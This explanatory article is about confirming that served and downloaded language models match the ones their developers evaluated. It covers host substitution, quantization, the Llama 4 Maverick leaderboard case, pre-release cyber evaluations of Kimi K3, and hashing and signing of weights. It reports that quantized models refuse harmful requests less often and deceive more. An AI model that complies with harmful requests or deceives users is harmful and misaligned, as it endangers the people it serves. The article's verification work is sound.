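# Confirming that released and hosted AI models are the ones their developers evaluated

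## What has to match for a served model to be the one that was evaluated?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, the surrounding software picks one, and the cycle repeats. The model's architecture (the layout of the calculation) and its weights (the numbers learned in training, usually billions of them) together determine those probabilities.

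Developers test a model before releasing it. They publish benchmark scores, meaning the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model gets right, and safety results, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or whether it could help someone make a weapon. These results describe the copy that the developer tested, with the settings the developer chose. People read them as a description of the model they are about to use, but that model may have been changed since testing or may run with different settings.

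### From the developer's test to the user's screen

Training produces a series of checkpoints, each a copy of the weights saved at one moment. The developer evaluates one checkpoint and announces its scores, but may release a different model. Tuning may continue after the tests, or the developer may quote the score of one variant and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 in 2025.

If the model is open-weight, the developer then publishes files that anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a fairly demanding standard for the term, requiring the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Someone may alter these files in distribution or convert them to a smaller format before a user downloads them. A closed model skips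 this stage because its developer keeps the weights. Users reach it only through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

People who have a model's files may still be unable to run them. The smallest recommended installation of Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs 16 data-centre GPUs at the model's full context length (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Ventor-QTest*). Most users therefore go to a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. An endpoint is the address at which one host serves one named model.

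The host may also quantize the model, which means storing or computing the weights with fewer bits (8 or 4 instead of 16, say) to save memory and money. Or it may answer with a different model altogether. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this model substitution and lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized version, a fine-tuned variant, or a model from a different family. The motives it lists include cutting costs and balancing load, where a busy host reroutes requests to whichever variant has capacity.

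A host with the right weights must also format the model's input correctly. A chat model receives a conversation as one long string, which the chat template builds by adding special markers to show who is speaking. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* compares two models tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B. One encloses each user message in a pair of instruction tags, while the other puts a role marker before every turn. Both perform drastically worse if their templates are swapped. Leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn can also make the model continue the user's message. These mistakes produce no error, so Hugging Face's blog post *Chat Templates* describes the damage as "severe, silent performance degradation".

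Finally, the sampling settings have to match. They control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The main one is temperature. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often. Hosts set defaults for temperature and maximum reply length, and they or their customers may add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

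### A served model in five parts

Because so much besides the weights shapes the answer, Wu and colleagues focus on the "served model instance, not weights in isolation". They describe what a host advertises in five parts, written C = (m, v, q, φ, E). The table shows these parts for an invented example, an endpoint where a host sells access to a model called Heron.

| Part | Invented endpoint | A change that a user could easily miss |
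|---|---|---|
| Model family (m) | Heron 70B Instruct | The host sends some requests to Heron 8B |
| Checkpoint or version (v) | The weights published on 3 March | The host still runs the February upload |
| Numerical precision (q) | 16-bit weights | The host loads a 4-bit copy |
| Decoding and serving settings (φ) | Temperature 0.7, replies up to 8,192 tokens, the developer's chat template | The host cuts replies off at 2,048 tokens |
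| API semantics (E) | Tool calls come back in the developer's format | The host's software garbles nested tool calls |

The scheme has no separate category for the chat template, which fits best among the serving settings. The scheme also matches how policy documents now use "model" and "system". The OECD's 2024 definition, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), describes a model as "a core component of an AI system", and users deal with the system rather than the model directly.

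If an endpoint's replies differ from what the advertised bundle should produce, the checker may conclude that something in the bundle is different, but text alone cannot show which part changed or whether anyone meant to change it. Wu and colleagues therefore include an honest host at the mild end of their list of host behaviour. This host runs the claimed weights with a different inference engine, tokenization or batching, and can fail the same test as a dishonest host.

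### Four standards of match

"The same model" can mean at least four things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The easiest standard to state is identical files, meaning that every bit of the host's weight files matches the developer's. Anyone who has the files can check this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit changes. The standard is strict enough that saving the same numbers in another file format fails it, because the hash changes even though the model's output stays the same.

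Identical output distribution concerns what comes out. Cai and colleagues write it as a hypothesis to test,

$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x,$$

where y is a reply, "spec" is the model the host advertises and "actual" is whatever answers. In words, each possible reply to each prompt is exactly as likely from the endpoint as from the real thing. Wu and colleagues add time to this. The equality has to hold in every period of serving, because a host may switch machines, number formats or routing rules from one hour to the next.

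Matching on benchmark scores requires only that the served model and the evaluated model get the same share of answers right on some test. Matching on safety behaviour requires that the served model refuse the same kinds of request as the evaluated one, resist the same attempts to persuade it to comply, and give no more dangerous help than the developer measured.

If the served model has the same output distribution as the evaluated model on every prompt, its scores and safety behaviour will also match, apart from random variation in sampling. Matching scores don't guarantee matching safety behaviour, or vice versa, and neither guarantees the same output distribution.

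A served model can have the same weight files as the evaluated one and still behave differently. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights of eleven models unchanged, so any hash check of the weights would have passed. They compressed only the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for each new token. With one 8-bit cache format in vLLM, a widely used serving program, a Qwen model answered 30.3% of the harmful requests it had refused at 16 bits. With a simulated 8-bit cache that used evenly spaced values, it answered only 0.2% of them, so ordinary noise does not explain the higher figure.

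Equal scores do not show that two files are identical. If one model answers questions 1 to 80 of a hundred correctly and another answers questions 21 to 100 correctly, both score 80%, but they disagree on 40 questions. Quantization has a milder effect of this kind in practice, changing individual answers while accuracy stays flat (Dutta and colleagues, 2024, cited in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, 2026). Safety can also worsen while scores hold steady. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quantized copies of six small models with their originals. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B made with GPTQ, a common method, a standard measure of text quality changed by 0.00 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 20.91 points. In seven of the eleven copies made with GPTQ or its rival AWQ, quality stayed within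 two points or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters and other language models did the grading, so the sizes of these drops may not carry over to larger systems.

### Why honest copies give different text

Even an honest host with the right files, template and settings will give replies that differ from those of a reference deployment, which is a copy of the model that the checker trusts and compares the endpoint with. The host's replies will also differ from those it gave an hour earlier.

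Random sampling is the obvious cause. At any temperature above 0, the software picks tokens at random, so two replies to the same prompt seldom match for long. In practice, replies still vary at temperature 0, although that setting should remove the randomness. In a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

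Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of these additions depends partly on the batch's size. The number of people using the endpoint at a given moment therefore affects the last digits of the model's probabilities.

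Sources disagree over this account. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads inside the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives the same result to the last bit. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, independently support the objection. When they ran each text twice on its own, no token changed, and changes appeared only when they ran the text in a batch. Batching looks like the main cause on a given machine, though a different type or number of GPUs also changes the arithmetic.

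A difference in the last digits changes the chosen token only where two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a small Qwen model run alone and in a batch of 32 over 32,640 token choices. The top token changed 62 times, or 0.19%, and every change fell among the 4.3% of choices with the narrowest gap between the two leading candidates. If changes came independently at that rate, about a third of 200-token replies would contain at least one, and the text after it may also differ because each token conditions all that follow.

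Scores can also vary with hardware and batch size. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature 0 on the problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve was 9.15 percentage points with the common 16-bit format bfloat16 and zero with 32-bit arithmetic. The contest is short, which exaggerates the effect. On a set of 500 problems, the bfloat16 figure was about 1 point.

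Hosts could remove the variation that comes from batching. With routines that always add in the same order, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies to its Feynman prompt, but its test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version in SGLang, another serving program. A host that competes on price has little reason to accept that slowdown. The guarantee also covers only one combination of hardware and software, so a checker with different GPUs could still see different text.

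Comparing one reply with another therefore shows very little, so most remote checks are statistical. The checker collects many replies from the endpoint and from the reference deployment, and tests whether they differ more than replies from faithful copies of the reference would. The test's false positive rate is how often it flags an honest host, and its power is the probability that it flags a host that departs from the reference. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a host lowers both rates, so a checker who does this to avoid false accusations will miss more quantized copies unless they collect more replies.

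### What a safety result is attached to

Refusals vary with the sampling settings too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the decision to refuse or comply flipped between repeated runs 7.8% of the time on average at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A refusal rate therefore applies to a checkpoint run at a particular temperature and, based on the results of Xu and colleagues, with a particular cache format.

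Results on dangerous capabilities depend on their conditions in the same way. A developer's finding that a checkpoint cannot carry out some step of a cyberattack covers only that checkpoint, with the tools and reply length the testers allowed. Further tuning could add the missing skill. Quantization is more likely to remove skill than to add it, but it can also weaken refusals. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization raised both deception and compliance with unsafe requests, and that instruction-following, refusal and deception each degraded independently of the others. A host that quantizes a model would therefore have to measure each of the developer's safety figures again on its own copy before quoting them.

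## When was the released model not the one announced or evaluated?

Near the end of a project, a developer usually has several candidate checkpoints, and it may publish scores from one that it never releases. The published scores then describe a different model from the released one, even before any host receives the files. The best-documented case is Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025.

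### The Maverick that people voted on

Much of the case turns on a leaderboard called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena (since renamed Arena), converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in games and sports. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated *d* points above its opponent should win this share of their contests:

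$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 15 points about 52%.

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) listed an Arena rating of 1417 among the model's main selling points and credited it to "an experimental chat version". The same post invited readers to download Llama 4 Maverick without explaining that the download was a different model from the one rated.

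Readers missed the phrase, including the programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on language models. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, reported that Maverick had taken second place on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then had to add a correction. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many other people noticed that the Arena model behaved very differently from the copies on other services, even when they used the system prompt that Meta recommended. The Arena entry had "Experimental" in its name, but heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that nothing there told voters that the results did not apply to the freely available model. It also notes that LMArena had no specific rule against entering customised versions.

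LMArena responded within days, in a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April. It wrote that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests for public review, promised to rank the downloadable version as well, and said it was changing its policy.

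The released contests give a fair idea of how customising changed the model's replies, which The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena turned on "style control", a correction for features such as length and formatting, the experimental model dropped from second place to fifth. The downloadable model stood 32nd by 12 April. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) notes that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

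A fall of thirty places may be less serious than it sounds. The Decoder adds that neighbouring models' ratings often differ only marginally, and that the older Qwen 2.5 then ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So the Arena results show that voters liked one Maverick more than the other, but they are little evidence of which was better at, for example, mathematics.

### Competing explanations

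People at Meta gave different explanations for the uneven results. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, blamed the services running the model. He wrote that Meta had released the files as soon as they were ready, and that he expected it to take several days to get the settings right in public implementations. He also denied that Meta had trained on benchmark questions. A spokesperson described the Arena entry as a chat-optimised version that Meta had experimented with. Mark Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview, which Willison quoted on 1 May, that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that would rank near the top of the Arena, and that the released model did not have that tuning.

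Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, made a broader accusation in a *Financial Times* interview in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, the problem extends beyond the Arena, and no single checkpoint had all the scores Meta advertised. LeCun was well placed to hear about this, but he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving on bad terms. The Decoder's account also does not name the benchmarks.

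These explanations are compatible with one another, and different tests bear on each.

Take the hosts first. Some of them really were serving Llama 4 badly. When Willison sent a long summarising task to Scout, Maverick's smaller sibling, through a service that forwards requests to several hosts, he got 20,000 tokens of looping nonsense. The same task sent directly to the host Groq produced a sensible but very short summary, under a cap of 2,048 tokens. To find out how much of the disappointment came from such faults, a checker can run the published files on a reference deployment with Meta's own template and settings. If the reference copy does well where the hosted copies did badly, Al-Dahle was right about those copies. LMArena's ranking of the downloadable model comes close to this test, and the model still finished far below the experimental one. (A badly configured copy would also have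 ranked low, so the result depends on LMArena having served the model properly.)

The effect of the extra tuning is harder to isolate, because only Meta has the experimental weights. An outsider can still send the prompts from the 2,000 released contests to a reference copy of the downloadable model and have people compare its replies blind with the experimental model's. Style control, which corrects for length and formatting, gives a rougher answer. The experimental model still ranked fifth after this correction, which suggests that length and formatting explain only part of its lead over the release.

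Testing LeCun's accusation fully would require repeating every benchmark in Meta's announcement on the downloaded weights, with Meta's prompts and marking rules. If all the scores matched the announcement, there would be no need to suppose a second model. Lower scores would be more ambiguous, since small choices in marking can change a score substantially. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, first gave Scout 36 points and Maverick 49 on its combined index. When it began to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", Scout rose to 43 and Maverick to 50, although neither model had changed.

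A model that has memorised answers from training on the test questions should do noticeably worse on new questions of the same difficulty. This comparison can't show which checkpoint Meta used, however. The simplest evidence of that would be a published hash of the checkpoint behind each score.

### How picking the best entry raises a score

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta was testing. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected samples of Arena contests between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous entries back to their developers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta just before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on LMArena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Developers could see the private results and did not have to publish them. Several of the researchers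 disclose in the paper that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

A developer that enters many variants of a model and publishes only the best result can overstate the model's rating, even if the variants are identical. Suppose a developer enters five identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200. Because a limited number of people vote on each copy, the measured ratings are slightly off, at 1188, 1195, 1201, 1207 and 1214. The average is 1201, close to the true rating, but the developer publishes 1214.

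The size of this bonus depends on the number of entries and how noisy each rating is. The next table uses an assumed standard error of 10 points, with errors that follow a bell curve, so about two thirds of measured ratings fall within 10 points of the true one.

| Identical copies entered | Expected rating of the best one (true rating 1200) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 5 | 1212 |
| 10 | 1215 |
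| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

The bonus grows quickly at first and then slowly. It shrinks as votes accumulate, because four times as many votes halve the standard error, which halves every gain in the table.

Singh and colleagues tried submitting multiple entries to the Arena themselves. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The researchers also entered two different late-stage candidates for the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

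In its published reply, LMArena objected that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, because with margins of about 21 points either way, two identical copies would differ by 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. But the objection doesn't answer the complaint that a developer who may choose between two noisy results will choose the higher one. The 38-point gap between the two larger candidates is harder to attribute to chance and probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked.

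The two sides also disagree widely about the size of the bonus. Singh and colleagues simulated testing several variants, but their paper gives the gain in the best rating as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's own analysis, based on real votes, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Most of the disagreement arises because the simulation uses variants that differ in true quality, while LMArena counted only noise. For 10 variants to produce a gain of 100 points, the differences in quality would have to be very large, with a standard deviation of around 65 points.

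*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that sets out LMArena's case, bases its central objection on this distinction. It argues that if the variants really differ, helping a developer find the best one is part of a benchmark's job, and only the part of the gain that comes from noise is a bias. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 10, as before. The winner's measured rating will then be about 34 points above the family average. Roughly four fifths of that lead is real and will remain however many new votes are collected.

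This is a good argument so long as the developer releases the winner. But Meta released a different version of Maverick from the one on the leaderboard, so even the real part of the gain belongs to a model that users cannot get. More votes would only have made that model's score more precise. Singh and colleagues also warn that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one in the public API. LMArena replied that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its having ranked the experimental Maverick second that April. Willison thought the reply also failed to address the incentive created by letting developers test dozens of versions and keep quiet about all but one. It is still unknown whether Meta chose its experimental version because it had the highest private score, since Singh and colleagues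 could count the variants but could not see their ratings.

Arena's rules have since become stricter. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, restricted the public leaderboard to models that people could use, but did not require a developer to release exactly the model it had tested. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires developers whose models appear on the Arena shortly before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the entry if the two turn out to differ, but the policy does not describe how it would find out. Developers may still test several variants privately, but a rating based on pre-release votes now counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes should reveal a substituted model or a rating that was high by chance, provided that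 Arena collects them on responses from the public endpoint.

### Disclosed variants, undisclosed variants and late changes

Not every mismatch is a deception. Sometimes a developer says openly that a score comes from a special version, and readers can disregard it. Sometimes a score is listed under the released model's name although a different model earned it, and readers have no reason to doubt it. Very often a developer keeps tuning the model after the tests, so the score describes a slightly older version and may be more or less accurate depending on how much the later tuning changed. Maverick falls between the first two cases, because Meta named the experimental version in its announcement, but the leaderboard entry would not have told voters or readers that the downloadable model was different.

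OpenAI was clearer about changing o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, though it disclosed the change late. It previewed o3 in December 2024 with results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that earlier models had done poorly on. The preview solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that the released model scored 53% at its medium reasoning setting. OpenAI had told the foundation that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use.

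Even so, the different weights may not account for the whole drop, because the released model also used less computing power per puzzle. The same difficulty arises with FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3, and the research group Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger setup, more computing power or a different selection of the problems. Isolating the effect of the change in model would require running both models on the same problems with the same computing power, but outsiders never had access to the preview.

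Reflection 70B shows how hard it can be to tell an undisclosed variant from a botched upload. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of a small company, HyperWrite, announced it as a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the best open model in the world. People who downloaded the files could not reproduce the scores, and Artificial Analysis found that the released model did worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said that the upload had gone wrong and gave some testers access to a private API, where the results were better. Those results were not evidence about the files, because the testers could not see which model was answering them. Some users concluded from the replies that the API was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

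Within days of the release, testers established that the published files did not reproduce the published scores. Anyone with only the download and the announcement could not easily have told whether the cause was a faulty upload, a different model behind the API or a bug in the scoring. In October 2024 Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied training data for the model, reran the benchmarks, got lower scores than those announced, and traced part of the gap to a bug in the original test code.

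### Safety tests on earlier checkpoints

Late changes matter more for safety findings, because thorough tests for dangerous capabilities take weeks and developers rarely stop work on the model while the tests run. OpenAI's system card for o1, the report on risks and safeguards released with the model in December 2024, is unusually explicit about such changes. External testers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour and the OpenAI staff who assessed catastrophic risks worked on a near-final checkpoint, while OpenAI ran its standard tests for disallowed content on the released version. According to the card, the changes in between were small improvements in post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run. They affected such things as formatting and following instructions, and the base model stayed the same. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied.

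The judgement may well be correct, but the developer made it, and readers of the card cannot test it. Rerunning a few of the most sensitive tests on the released checkpoint would make it easier to accept. If the results matched those from the near-final checkpoint, the remaining results would probably carry over too.

Government evaluators face a similar but more pressing problem with open-weight models. A closed model's developer can add safeguards after release or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stresses that these options are permanently lost once weights are public. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test before release, when they cannot yet download the model.

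This happened with Kimi K3, a very large model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint study of the model's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on two tests. ExploitBench has 41 tasks in which a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web code in Chrome and tries to build a working attack from it. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a model has to take over in 32 steps.

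Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

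The evaluators do not say in their assessment how they accessed the model. The weights were not yet public, so the evaluators must have used either a copy hosted by someone else or files that Moonshot had shared privately. A hosted copy seems more likely, because they explain that the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to a selection of their usual tests. As a result, their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

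TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI updated their page on 12 August, but it does not report that they reran the tests on the released files or compared those files with what they had tested. UK AISI said in July that it intended to test Kimi K3 itself once the weights were out, but it does not appear to have published the result. The official findings therefore describe the model as it was served in July. They apply to the downloadable model if Moonshot released the same checkpoint and the settings were comparable. Both are plausible, but the assessment gives no evidence about either.

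The closest thing to an independent check is *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, in which the security company Irregular reports tests on a copy it describes as self-hosted, using three other sets of tasks. The results are broadly similar to the governments'. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, became the first open-weight model to solve a task in Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, and stayed behind the strongest closed models. This makes it less likely that the files Moonshot released were much weaker or stronger than the model the governments tested, but it can't rule out a smaller difference, because the two studies share no tests.

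Even when evaluators test a model after its release, it can be unclear what they tested. UK AISI says in a note on prices that it did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models in its July comparison, which included GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so it must have used other hosts or its own machines. If it used another host, the results would describe that host's copy of the model.

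Evaluators also create some mismatches on purpose. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most that each model could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, as both evaluators state, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get out of them.

Kimi K3's successor gives a reason for caution about OpenAI's argument for o1 that results carry over when only the post-training has changed. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, and Moonshot described how it had measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.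 If a developer can lower a dangerous capability through post-training, a finding about that capability may not hold after another round of post-training. An evaluator who tested the model before Moonshot reduced this ability would have overestimated the ability of the version the public could download. If a later round restored the ability, earlier results would underestimate it, which is the more dangerous error.

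## What do file hashes and signatures prove about downloaded weights?

Requiring identical files is the strictest of the four standards of match, and it is easy to check for published weights. But a match shows only that the two copies are the same. The developer may have tested a different checkpoint, and if the original file was badly made, an exact copy has the same defects.

### Checking a download

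The usual way to compute a file's hash is SHA-256, a public procedure whose result is usually written as 64 characters. The value for the text "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the value for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a given SHA-256 value, so two files with the same value can be treated as identical.

A large model comes as many weight files, plus small files that hold the tokenizer, the chat template and the default settings. Many developers publish these files as a repository on the Hugging Face Hub, a website that stores models and keeps their past versions. Git, the version-control system behind the Hub, gives each version (a commit) a 40-character identifier. This identifier is a hash that Git computes from the list of files and their hashes, among other things, so changing any file, even a small one, changes the identifier.

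A careful downloader first finds the full identifier of the commit the developer released and downloads exactly that commit. The downloader then computes the SHA-256 hash of each weight file on disk and compares it with a value the developer has published elsewhere.

The first step, which programmers call pinning, is easy to skip. By default, the Hub's tools fetch the latest version of the main branch, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, so the same command may download different files at different times. Asking for a tag such as "v1.0" is hardly safer, because whoever controls the repository can attach the tag to new files. Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security mistakes, therefore has a rule, *B615*, that flags any download that names only a branch or a tag.

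Commit identifiers also have a weakness, because Git traditionally computes them with SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same value. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* explains that the Hub identifies large files by their SHA-256 values. A downloader who also records those values doesn't have to depend on SHA-1.

Only the last step protects against an attacker. If someone steals a developer's password and replaces a weight file, the Hub will display the new file's hash, and everyone who compares the two will find a match. A hash from the same page as the file can therefore reveal a damaged or incomplete download but not a replaced file. The same limit applies to a command that hanouticelina (2025) wrote for Hugging Face's tools to compare the files on a user's disk with the checksums on the Hub. A hash from the developer's website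 or technical report is much better evidence, since the attacker would have to alter that too. A hash that a colleague recorded before the break-in would also work.

### Signatures and identities

A digital signature achieves much the same thing as publishing hashes by a second route, and is more convenient. The developer keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature from some data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. A thief who has the developer's Hub password but not the private key can upload an altered file but can't produce a valid signature for it.

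The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing program hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file. The downloader's program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and rejects the model if any hash differs. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature over the manifest instead of a signature for each file. With separate signatures, someone could combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another, and every file would still pass.

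The downloader also has to know whose key it is. Many signers use a free service called Sigstore. When a signer logs in, for example with a company email account, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate linking the key to that account. It also records this in a public log from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed. A company that watches the log can discover that someone else has signed a model in its name.

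A signature protects downloaders only if they check the signer's name, because an impostor can get a Sigstore certificate in the impostor's own name and produce a valid signature. The verification command therefore requires users to enter the identity they expect. For its Granite models, IBM tells users to enter an IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service.

Adoption of signing is patchy. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which makes it the clearest case of routine signing. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) counts Google's model site Kaggle as a hub that has integrated signing, but it describes a prototype in which the site automatically signs each model with the uploader's identity. In June 2026 Hugging Face (2026) introduced a way for developers' automated systems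 to publish without a stored password. This should reduce the risk from stolen passwords, but it only checks the uploader and doesn't give downloaders a signature they can verify.

A signature from NVIDIA proves that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match the ones the model's developer evaluated. The worked example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model that Meta developed and evaluated. Its version label, "bf16-tool-calling-fix", suggests that NVIDIA's copy differs from Meta's original. Anyone relying on Meta's test results would still have to compare the copy with Meta's files. Users following the instructions also download NVIDIA's certificate from NGC, the service that supplies the model and the signature. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace all three, so it is safer to use a copy of the certificate saved earlier.

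### One model in several files

Many people who run models on their own computers use files that someone else has converted to GGUF, the single-file format of the program llama.cpp, and usually quantized as well, instead of the developer's original files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines how far an outsider can trace such files back to the original. One of its test cases, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, shows what happens to the hashes during conversion.

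A model's weights consist of tensors, which are named tables of numbers. If someone splits the developer's single weights file into four, the file hashes no longer match, although all the numbers are the same. A checker can avoid this problem by hashing each tensor separately, along with its name, shape and number format, and comparing the results with the hashes of the developer's tensors.

Next, someone converts the model to a 16-bit GGUF file. The converter renames tensors and may also change the number format, for example from bfloat16 to fp16, another 16-bit format that rounds differently. If the format changes, the tensor hashes no longer match the developer's, and confirming the file requires repeating the conversion. Liu and Tsai did this with the converter version the publisher named and reproduced the published file bit for bit. A newer version produced the same tensors but different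 descriptive data at the start of the file, so the file hashes differed, but the matching tensor hashes showed that the weights were the same.

Finally, someone quantizes the 16-bit file to 4 bits. This changes almost all the stored numbers, so comparing hashes with the original is useless. The only way to get an exact match is to repeat the quantization under the same conditions.

| What someone does to the model | File hashes | Tensor hashes | How to confirm the result |
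|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the weights among more files | Change | Stay the same | Compare the tensors |
| Edits the chat template inside a GGUF file | Change | Stay the same | Compare the tensors, then read the template |
| Converts the weights to 16-bit GGUF | Change | Change if the number format or layout changes | Repeat the conversion |
| Quantizes the weights to 4 bits | Change | Change | Repeat the quantization |

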